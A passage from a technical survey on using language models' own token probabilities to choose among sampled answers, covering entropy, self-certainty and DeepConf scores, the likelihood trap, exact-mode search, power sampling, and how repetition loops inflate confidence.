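It can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when every token in the answer is forced.

Applying this formula to the three answers requires probabilities for the tokens the model did not sample, so we assume a vocabulary of five tokens in which the four unsampled ones share the leftover probability equally. The scores are then −0.88 for A, −0.78 for B and −0.19 for C. As with the mean, the loop (C) scores highest because the model is almost certain of each token in the later steps.

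Kang and colleagues also tested two related scores, the sum of the squared probabilities (a form of Gini impurity) and −exp(*H*ₜ), both averaged over the answer. The exponential gives more weight to a few very uncertain steps. Another score, probability disparity, is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens. Despite its name, the "trajectory-level entropy" in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the mean log-probability, so it does depend on the sampled tokens.

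### Self-certainty

Kang and colleagues define self-certainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution *U* to the model's distribution, averaged over the answer. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\, p_t(j)\big)$$

Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and higher values mean more certainty. Jin and colleagues expand the divergence that defines it as log *V* plus the average log-probability over the vocabulary, which reverses the sign of the correct value. A program that maximized the printed expression would select the least certain answer. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) uses the correct sign and applies the score to individual reasoning steps, sampling several candidates for the next step and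 continuing from the most certain one.

Self-certainty uses the divergence from *U* to *p*. The reverse divergence, from *p* to *U*, equals log *V* minus the entropy, so it ranks answers exactly as negative entropy does. Entropy weights each token's logarithm by its probability, so unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight of 1/*V*, so the score depends mostly on unlikely tokens, which make up nearly all of the vocabulary.

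Two distributions over five tokens show how far this can go.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Gap between top two | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.397, and 0.001 three times | 0.69 | 0.20 | 2.82 |
| 0.9, and 0.025 four times | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.36 |

Most people would call the second distribution more certain, and it is also more certain as measured by entropy or by the gap between the top two probabilities. But self-certainty is twice as high for the first distribution, because three of its tokens have probabilities near zero.

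Rewriting the formula shows why. A model first computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In terms of the logits *z*, self-certainty at one step is

$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j - \log V$$

When one token dominates, the first term is close to the highest logit, so self-certainty measures how far that logit is above the average across the vocabulary. The gap between the highest and second-highest logits has little effect.

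Self-certainty can be high even when the model's probability is split between two tokens. Whether this is a fault depends on the tokens. If they are "so" and "therefore", the choice between them doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct, and entropy would lower the score for no good reason. If they are 12 and 13 as the result of a sum, the choice affects whether the answer is correct, but self-certainty may still be high because the model gives very little probability to the thousands of tokens that aren't numbers.

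The weight on unlikely tokens is a concern with large vocabularies. If half the tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 drop from a probability of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰, less than 0.02 percent of the probability moves. This would almost never change what the model writes, but it raises self-certainty by 2.3. For comparison, Kang and colleagues print two answers to a word problem about buying 16 glasses, where every second glass costs 60 percent of the full price, and their scores differ by only 0.68. The correct answer, $64, has a self-certainty of 17.81. The wrong answer, $12.50, has 17.13 and comes from cutting the price by 40 percent from each glass to the next. The probabilities of very unlikely tokens may shift in useful ways when a model has good grounds for its answer, but the formula does not guarantee it. The correct answer is also longer and set out in numbered steps, so this pair alone can't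 show what raised its score.

Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform reference distribution with the token frequencies in the model's own answers to a set of training problems. They recommend the uniform version because the alternative did worse on problems from a different source.

With the same five-token vocabulary as before, self-certainty is 0.80 for answer A, 0.83 for B and 2.90 for C. Self-certainty has no upper limit, and a step in the loop, where the token has probability 0.99, scores 3.19, almost four times as much as a step in B.

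### Vocabulary size, temperature and truncation

Self-certainty also changes with the size of the vocabulary. A step where the top token has a probability of 0.8 and the others share the rest equally scores 0.83 with a vocabulary of five tokens but 1.61 with one of 32,000. Scores from two models with different vocabularies are therefore a poor guide to which model is more certain. This does not affect best-of-n with a single model, because every answer uses the same vocabulary.

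A program that scores answers with temperature-adjusted probabilities can rank them differently from one that uses the original probabilities. A temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a short proof that entropy always rises with temperature, but it rises more for some distributions than for others. At a temperature of 1, the close contest in the table above (0.6 against 0.397) has an entropy of 0.69, slightly lower than the 0.78 of a step in B. At a temperature of 0.6 the order reverses, with the contest at 0.64 and the step in B at 0.21.

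Truncation causes a worse problem. A common form, called top-p, keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a given total probability and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single excluded token makes self-certainty infinite, and all the answers would then tie. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) notes the same effect in a related divergence, which becomes infinite at a temperature of zero because only one token keeps any probability. Rounding very small probabilities down to zero would also make self-certainty infinite, but computing the score directly from the logits avoids this.

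The mean log-probability stays finite after truncation, but it favors loops more. With top-p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.99 is the only one left, so its adjusted probability is 1 and its log-probability is 0. The last 180 tokens of C would therefore not lower its total log-probability. Kang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, but their formula uses the distribution computed from the logits before either adjustment. Anyone reproducing such a score needs to know which distribution it used.

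### Token confidence and the weakest window

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method known as DeepConf, whose basic measure uses only the *k* most likely tokens at each step:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t(j)$$

*C*ₜ is self-certainty computed over only the *k* most probable tokens. If *k* covered the whole vocabulary, of size *V*, the two would differ only by the constant log *V*. Fu and colleagues call the average of *C*ₜ over an answer "self-certainty", so the same name refers to two scores that can rank answers differently. The top-*k* version also works with interfaces that return only the top few log-probabilities.

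A high value means that the listed tokens have low probabilities. This indicates confidence because a confident model gives nearly all the probability to the first token and leaves very little for the others. With *k* = 1, only the first token would be listed, and the score would reward a low top probability. The choice of *k* can also reverse a ranking. For the two five-token distributions above, *k* = 2 gives 0.72 and 1.90, in agreement with entropy, while *k* = 3 gives 2.78 and 2.49, in agreement with self-certainty.

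Token confidence can rise as probability spreads beyond the top *k* tokens, so it isn't lowest when the model is most uncertain. With *k* set to 20, it equals 3.0 if 20 tokens share all the probability equally, but 10.4 if all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely. Real models rarely spread probability that evenly.

Averaging token confidence over a long answer can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore average it over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and score the answer by its lowest window average. They also tried averaging the lowest tenth of the windows, and averaging only the last 2,048 tokens on the grounds that a solution often goes wrong near its end.

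The next table shows these scores for the three answers, using a 20-token window and the five-token vocabulary with *k* = 5. For B and C, only full windows are counted.

| Score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 2.41 | 2.44 | 4.51 | C |
| Last window | 2.41 | 2.44 | 4.80 | C |
| Lowest tenth of windows | 2.41 | 2.44 | 3.16 | C |
| Lowest window | 2.41 | 2.44 | 1.94 | B |

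B wins on the lowest window because C's low-confidence first 20 tokens now reduce its score, however confident the rest is. This safeguard is limited, because with a window of 25 tokens or more, every window includes enough of the loop for C to win. A loop that was predictable from its first token would win with any window size.

Like the sum, the lowest window can only fall or stay the same as an answer gets longer. Fu and colleagues use this to save computation, by stopping an answer as soon as its current window drops below a threshold. But it also puts long answers at a disadvantage, since they have more windows in which confidence can drop. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, explains how large that disadvantage should be. In the reasoning Mallappa recorded, confidence drifted slowly from token to token. Averaging does not remove slow drift, so a longer answer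 has more chances to include a stretch of low confidence, even if its reasoning is sound. If confidence instead varied independently from one token to the next, averaging 2,048 values would shrink the variation about 45-fold, and the lowest window would barely depend on length.

An answer shorter than the window contains only one window, so its score is its average token confidence. In Mallappa's data, 44 percent of the finished answers to competition problems and 75 percent of those to school problems were this short. A, B and C are also shorter than DeepConf's usual window of 2,048 tokens, so they are scored by their average confidence and the looping answer gets the highest score.

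## Search and rating studies of the most probable text

Researchers have studied what language models rank highest, either by searching for high-likelihood text or by asking people to rate texts of different likelihoods. Much of this work dates from 2017 to 2020 and used models far weaker than today's.

### Wider beams and exact search in translation

A wider beam keeps more partial translations at each step, so it usually finds a more probable translation. In older statistical systems, this typically improved translation quality too. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that, in almost every case, quality peaked at some beam width and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because the translations got shorter. Dividing each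 translation's model score by its length raised peak quality for five of the eight pairs, but quality still fell at widths beyond 30 to 50.

Murray and Chiang widened the beam of a Russian–English system to 1,000. BLEU dropped by more than 20 points compared with a beam of 10, and 37.3 percent of the translations were empty. Tuning their per-token bonus for the wide beam recovered 22 points, which brought the score to within a point of their best result. Nearly all of this system's drop in BLEU therefore came from length.

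Wider beams can also make a translation system copy the source sentence more often. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that an English–French system copied the source 2.6 percent of the time with a beam of 1 and 3.5 percent with a beam of 20. When they added copies to the data in an experiment with an English–German system, a 10 percent noise level cut accuracy by more than half at every beam width except greedy decoding. Wider beams improved translations on the clean portion of the data, which suggests that the copies caused much of the harm.

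Stahlberg and Byrne went beyond wide beams and searched for the exact mode of 2,169 English–German test sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translations | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

Beam search with a beam size of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences, and a beam size of 100 still missed it for 53.6 percent. For almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. The system translated well only because its search failed so often. A larger and more accurate model reduced the problem, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

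Banning very short outputs helped little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still less than half as long as the source. Length normalization worked much better. On roughly half of the test set, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU using the sum of token log-probabilities and 36.4 using their mean, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam search of width 10. But the search only considered a limited range of lengths, such as up to 1.2 times the source length. This excluded the long loops that score well on the mean, and chatbot answers have no such natural limit.

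### Repetition in open-ended text

A story or a conversation can continue in many ways, unlike a translation, which has to follow its source sentence. In such open-ended text, high-likelihood output typically fails by being repetitive. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Holtzman and colleagues observed in 2019 that maximizing likelihood in open-ended text leads to extremely repetitive sentences.

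Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured repetition in text generated by greedy decoding. They trained a 16-layer language model and used it to continue openings from text outside its training data. On average, 43 percent of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text.

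Some of this tendency was present even when all the preceding text was human-written. The model's most probable next token had already appeared in the last 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the token that actually came next. The model's top predictions also used fewer different tokens than the real text, 11,600 compared with 18,900.

Welleck and colleagues blamed the standard training objective and reduced repetition by training the model to give repeated tokens less probability. However, as with the biased coin, even a perfect model's top predictions would be less varied than real text. The 43 percent figure is harder to explain this way, although once a model starts repeating itself, further repetition also tends to become more likely.

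Greedy decoding produces one text per prompt, which may be neither the most probable text nor one that sampling would produce. Measuring how quality changes with likelihood across sampled texts is more useful for judging best-of-n.

### The likelihood trap study

Zhang and colleagues measured how human ratings of text from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 varied with the text's log-probability. They gave the model the first 20 words of news articles and had it write continuations of exactly 30 tokens. They chose 100 continuations covering a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings generally rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and fell at higher values.

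The turning point is a log-probability of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 6.9. For an article about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation about one of the players had a log-probability of −74. Another continuation, which finished its first sentence and then restarted the article from the beginning, had a log-probability of −14, or a perplexity of 1.6.

Every continuation had 30 tokens, so none could score well by stopping early, and dividing log-probability by length would not change their ranking. Length therefore does not explain the trap in this study.

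The exact position of the turning point is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues plotted averages of five sentences each, so the curve has only about 20 points. Their raters also often disagreed. In a follow-up test, Fleiss's kappa was only 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues used the result to design a method called selective sampling. It draws complete texts from the model and rejects any with a log-probability above −58.09. Among the rest, it accepts more probable texts more often. In a larger study, with nearly 10,000 samples and over 38,000 paired ratings, selective sampling did worse than every token-by-token method they tested.

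One likely reason is that a single cutoff doesn't suit every prompt. Another is that two texts with the same likelihood can differ in quality depending on how the program sampled them. In a separate test, raters compared an ordinary sample with a continuation that had the same log-probability but was sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and they clearly preferred the lower-temperature one. So in best-of-n, choosing an ordinary sample with a high score does not produce the kind of text that a lower temperature would have.

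### How often best-of-n reaches the trap

If a share *q* of a model's samples lies beyond the turning point, the chance that a batch of n contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

When it does, selecting by the sum returns one of them. Setting *q* to 0.5 percent, the upper limit Zhang and colleagues give, yields the 27 percent calculated earlier for a batch of 64. But they also report that for some prompts the cutoff would remove nearly half of the samples, a case covered in the last column of the table. The 5 percent column uses an invented value between the two.

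| n | *q* = 0.5% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 19% | 94% |
| 16 | 8% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 0.5 percent figure matches a histogram for a single prompt, so 27 percent at n = 64 is not a limit for prompts in general. Samples past the cutoff are also not always worse. For the prompts where the cutoff removed nearly half the samples, Zhang and colleagues say that the remaining ones were of lower quality, so the true turning point there was presumably higher. Text just past the turning point is almost as good as text just before it, whereas a continuation that restarts the article, at −14, is much further past it.

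The histogram describes ordinary samples from the model. A program that samples at a low temperature will draw more high-likelihood text, so it will cross the line more often with the same n.

### Exact modes of instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 only continues text, whereas developers train current chat models to answer requests. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact modes of three related seven-billion-parameter models on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of the prompts with the original LLaMA, 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco had both learned from complete answers to users, which plausibly explains why their modes were empty less often.

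Whether the mode was empty depended on the type of request. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one answer. Alpaca and Guanaco still had empty modes for some prompts, which were generally much more open-ended. Empty modes were also more common for prompts with longer reference answers, even though the probability of an empty answer stayed about the same or fell, as expected from the arithmetic of early stopping.

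Tuned models also still had failures that length normalization would not reliably remove, such as Alpaca's placeholder tag. Guanaco's most probable output was often a piece of the prompt.

Yoshida and colleagues excluded degenerate outputs from their searches by fixing the output length. The most probable translations and story endings were then nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. This seems to conflict with the likelihood trap, which also appeared at a fixed length. A plausible explanation is that Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches only up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for repetition, while Zhang and colleagues used 30.

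For longer answers from the original LLaMA, the researchers guided beam search with a classifier trained to recognize outputs that a reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred the guided answer 55.0 percent of the time and the ordinary beam search answer 30.5 percent of the time. High-likelihood text can therefore be useful if something other than likelihood screens out the bad cases, but in this experiment the screening relied on a reward model.

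### Likelihood and reward after preference training

Many developers tune chat models by reinforcement learning, raising the score from a reward model while keeping the chat model close to its starting point. If *p* is the starting model and *r* is the reward, the ideal result of this training is a model *q* with

$$\log q(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here β controls how closely the tuned model stays to the starting one, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a prompt. To the extent that training reaches this ideal, choosing the answer with the highest summed log-probability under the tuned model combines the starting model's likelihood with the reward. A junk answer that begins 10 nats ahead of a good one falls behind it only if its reward is lower by more than 10β, so tuning can reduce the problem without eliminating it.

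Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, examined how probability relates to reward in a tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They sampled 2,000 answers to 1,000 prompts and repeated this with 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. For each answer they recorded the reward and the log-probability under the model before tuning.

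The rank correlation between log *p* and reward was 0.38 across individual answers, but −0.93 when Tan and colleagues averaged over large collections of answers. The reversal follows from the formula, because large collections sampled from *q* have nearly the same average log *q*, so a higher average log *p* means a lower average reward. Collections sampled at higher temperatures had lower log-probabilities and higher rewards.

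Best-of-n compares individual answers, so the positive correlation is more relevant than the −0.93, which shouldn't be read as evidence against choosing probable answers. The positive correlation is still weak evidence, because it mixes answers to different prompts and uses the untuned model's probabilities. Quality can also drop at the very highest probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-2, even when the overall correlation is positive.

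### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Recent experiments on reasoning problems give high-likelihood text a much better record. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing answers from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable answer. Selective sampling targeted the same distribution, except for its cutoff.

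Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, so it is not equivalent to sampling from the power distribution, which sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with a model that starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. A temperature of 0.25 raises the chance of guessing to about 84 percent. If planning always leads to one answer, while guessing splits evenly among six, the planned answer has a probability of 0.4 and each guess has 0.1. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 then gives the planned answer about 98 percent of the time.

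Like a search for the mode, this helps when the wrong answers are scattered and hurts when the good ones are.

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require raising the probability of every possible answer to a power and adding up the results, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version, and is more likely to accept more probable versions. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block. For a typical answer, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

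Sharpening whole answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 74.8 percent on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5 percent. A temperature of 0.25 alone reached 69.0 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require sharpening whole answers. The reinforcement-learned model's answers also clustered where the original model's mean log-probability was highest. This suggests that the high-likelihood answers these methods reach in mathematics are often correct.

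Karan and Du also tested power sampling on general requests, using another language model as the judge and adjusting win rates for length. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05 to 8.59 percent. With Phi-3.5-mini, an instruction-tuned model, it did better than ordinary sampling (17.65 against 14.82 percent) but slightly worse than low-temperature sampling (18.15 percent). The answers to these more open-ended prompts did not collapse into junk, although the judge was a model and the sharpening was moderate. On mathematics, accuracy was highest at an exponent of α = 4 and fairly stable above 2. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has since tested exponents up to 16.

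The answers to mathematics problems got longer, averaging 679 tokens instead of 600, even though a distribution based on summed log-probability should favour short answers. The use of blocks may explain this, because the program mostly compares versions that have reached the same length. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) avoids the issue by defining a separate power distribution for each length.

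### When the sampler reaches its target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, offer a simpler explanation, that the length bias is missing because the samplers never get close to the power distribution. They found that with realistic amounts of computation, the samplers mostly keep whichever candidate is most probable, and changing α makes little difference. One sampler, Power-SMC, develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run, all 64 final answers descended from only six distinct beginnings.

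Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution itself as a target by training models to match it, with log-probability as the reward, a method they call Power-RLOO. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers, while the instruction-tuned version did not collapse and gave their best results. They suggest that chat training gives a model a strong enough prior over answer length to counter the bias towards short answers. As in translation, inaccurate search had kept the base model from producing its most probable outputs.

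They also ran ordinary best-of-n, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 and selecting by either the sum or the mean. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature of 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-n, sum | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n, mean | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
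| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so most of the differences between the selection methods are too small to interpret. The clearest difference is for the base model, where the mean beat the sum by 4.6 points and the sum did no better than a single low-temperature sample. This is consistent with a bias towards short answers that instruction tuning has weakened. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the sum and the mean were within 0.1 points of each other for all three models.

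These experiments left little room for long loops. Karan and Du capped answers at 3,072 tokens and Talwar and colleagues at 1,564, while reasoning models can write far more before they answer. So the mean's good results here don't show that it would be safe with longer outputs.

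## Probability measurements inside repeated text

In the earlier three-answer example, each repeated token in the looping answer had an invented probability of 0.99. Real models often assign even higher probabilities to repeated text, and these probabilities rise as the repetition continues.

### Each copy makes the next one more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times, fed the result to a language model with 750 million parameters, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

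The study tracked three quantities for each copy of the repeated text. The average token probability is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy. The rate of increase is the share of tokens with a higher probability than in the first copy. The winner rate is the share of tokens that have gained probability since the first copy and are also the model's top choice, so greedy decoding would copy them.

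The rate of increase was already above 90 percent for all three kinds of text after a single earlier copy. All three measures kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, so a model most readily repeats the high-likelihood text that greedy decoding produces.

Human writing rarely repeats a sentence immediately, and in the Wikipedia text only about 0.02 percent of sentences repeated the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that models learn a shortcut, which is to copy what followed the same words earlier in the context. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, "oranges" is an easy guess. Copying is useful for names and set phrases, but it can also trap a model in a loop.

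In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the test to eleven newer models and 200 repetitions. After one earlier copy, the median token probability was above 0.95 on every model. After 200 copies, the median ranged from about 0.9975 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model to within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. At 0.9975, each token lowers the summed log-probability by only 0.0025, so hundreds of repeated tokens lower it less than one ordinary word does.

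The probability of repeated text also depends on how the repetition started. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, collected loops that small Pythia models had produced after human-written openings. They then prompted the same models with two copies of each repeated passage, which produced the same loops. The natural loops had high probabilities almost from the start, while the prompted ones began with low probabilities that rose quickly. Short repetitions with identical wording can therefore get different scores, although entropy soon fell to a low level in both cases.

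Before these experiments, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, had linked repetition to low surprisal. In their 200-token GPT-2 texts, the share of repeated tokens fell almost linearly as average surprisal rose, largely regardless of the sampling method. When they restricted sampling to a few likely tokens, perplexity dropped as the text got longer and the text became repetitive, which they named the "boredom trap". Repetition of whole sentences mostly disappeared above 2.5 bits per token, a perplexity of about 5.7. Quality began to fall at a similar perplexity, 6.9, in Zhang and colleagues' likelihood trap study, although that study used a larger GPT-2.

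### Why loops are hard to leave

The probability that a loop continues for another *m* copies is a product:

$$P(m \text{ more copies}) = Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_m$$

Each *Q* is the product of the token probabilities in one copy. If the repeated sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance of another 50 copies is only about 1 in 23,000. That chance rises to 8 percent at 0.9975 and 90 percent at 0.9999. Self-reinforcement raises these probabilities, so a loop that would probably have ended soon can fill the rest of the answer.

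Truncation can remove every token that would end the repetition. With top-p at 0.9, a token that reaches a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate. Chen and Wang found that between 71 and 100 percent of their test passages, depending on the model, had no way out of the repetition during the last ten repetitions they measured. Without truncation, a way out always exists, but its probability may be too low to matter. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, Qwen3-4B still looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 answers to prompts for lists, tables and similar output, compared with 59 under its recommended settings. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number of looping answers to 24.

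Comparing a token's log-probability with its expected value does not expose a loop either. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, analyzed a monitor that adds up

$$\log p_t(y_t) + H_t$$

over the tokens of an answer. When the model samples from the same distribution that the monitor uses, this quantity averages zero at every step. Inside a confident loop, both terms are close to zero, so the total barely moves. Each repeated token is exactly as surprising as the model's distribution implies, and a program has to look at the text itself to see the repetition.

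A model's internal activations also show when its reasoning is stuck in repetition. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) found distinctive patterns in them at the paragraph breaks of such reasoning. But the usual confidence scores use only the output probabilities.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which leaves more room for loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They allowed 30,000 tokens per response and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the share of looping responses under greedy decoding.

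| Parameters | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 76% | 30% |
| 7 billion | 49% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 4% |

Distillation trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model in the last column is the teacher of the two smaller ones. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, and harder problems usually caused more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to hard problems and 13 percent of its responses to easy ones.

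Pipis and colleagues also plotted the highest next-token probability at each step of two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B. In one, the model kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order, and in the other, it kept rechecking the same sums of three digits. The top probability varied widely before the final loop and then climbed towards 1. The sample is small, but it shows that the effect Xu and colleagues measured with artificial repetitions also occurs in loops that a model enters by itself.

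Pipis and colleagues attribute the repetition to errors in learning, and demonstrated two mechanisms with small models trained on a graph puzzle. In the first, the model reaches a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The training examples take the correct branch 70 percent of the time and return to the start 30 percent of the time. A model that hasn't learned to identify the correct branch splits the 70 percent evenly, giving each branch 14 percent. Returning to the start, at 30 percent, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. In real reasoning, the equivalent would be restating a known fact when the next step is hard to find.

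In the second mechanism, smaller errors persist. When the five branches should have been equally likely, the trained model gave some of them slightly higher probability, and its most likely branch stayed the same between consecutive visits to the junction about 80 percent of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to branches that had already failed.

Neither mechanism requires confidence to grow during the loop. In one version of the puzzle, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant over repeated visits. When Pipis and colleagues made 1 in 1,000 training examples a loop, that probability rose towards 1. A small amount of repetitive text in a real model's training data could plausibly have the same effect.

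### The uncertain stretch before a loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of loop. A statement loop repeats sentences, often the same failed attempt at a solution. A numerical loop repeats digits, typically during a long calculation such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places.

Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell into statement loops on 45 percent of them and numerical loops on 17 percent. Instruction-tuned models without special reasoning training had statement loops on fewer than 3 percent, but numerical loops on 18 to 25 percent. These rates are far higher than in normal use. With decoding settings they call "balanced", the same distilled model looped on only 7 percent of AIME 2025 problems.

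Entropy dropped sharply towards zero when either kind of loop began. Before statement loops, however, the text contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", after which models tend to be uncertain how to continue. The sentences in this stretch were worded differently but repeated the same ideas. On average, a detector based on the model's activations gave warnings 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the verbatim repetition. It missed about a quarter to a third of the loops and raised false alarms on a similar share of normal responses.

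This matters for the choice between averaging confidence over the whole answer and using only the window with the lowest confidence. The next table uses invented token confidences of 14 for ordinary text, 11 for an uncertain stretch and 22 for repeated text. Each looping answer has 6,000 tokens before the loop and 24,000 in it, and the window is DeepConf's usual 2,048 tokens.

| Answer | Average | Lowest window |
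|---|---|---|
| Sound answer of 6,000 tokens | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Loop after 2,048 uncertain tokens | 20.2 | 11.0 |
| Loop after 200 uncertain tokens | 20.4 | 13.7 |
| Loop with no uncertain stretch | 20.4 | 14.0 |
| Finished answer, 6,000 ordinary and 600 repeated tokens | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Finished answer, 1,000 ordinary and 200 repeated tokens | 15.3 | 15.3 |

As in the earlier example, the average score favors the looping answers. The lowest-window score ranks a looping answer clearly below the sound one only when the uncertain stretch is long. A 200-token stretch lowers the score by only 0.3, which ordinary variation between answers could easily cancel.

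The evidence that real confidence scores dip in this way is indirect. Duan and colleagues counted words from a list of tokens that usually have high entropy. A few uncertain words can also have little effect on an average over 2,048 tokens. Numerical loops may have no uncertain stretch, because they tend to grow out of digits that were already repeating. The lowest window is therefore a more promising safeguard against statement loops than against numerical ones.

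### Loops and the token limit

Many responses with long loops never reach the scoring step. A response that is still looping at the token limit usually has no final answer, so when the task is a mathematics problem, a program that compares answers can discard it. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open reasoning models on programming tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. They found loops in 94 percent of the responses that used up the limit while still reasoning, but detected them in only 1 percent of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer.

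The second figure may be too favorable because the detector searched for repetition that continued to the end of the reasoning, so it would miss a loop that the model had escaped. It also required at least 2,000 characters of repeated text.

Responses can also run out of tokens without looping. Ettifouri and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on school mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Up to 49 percent of the wrong responses hit the limit, but verbatim loops took up at most 4 percent of the tokens, even in failed responses.

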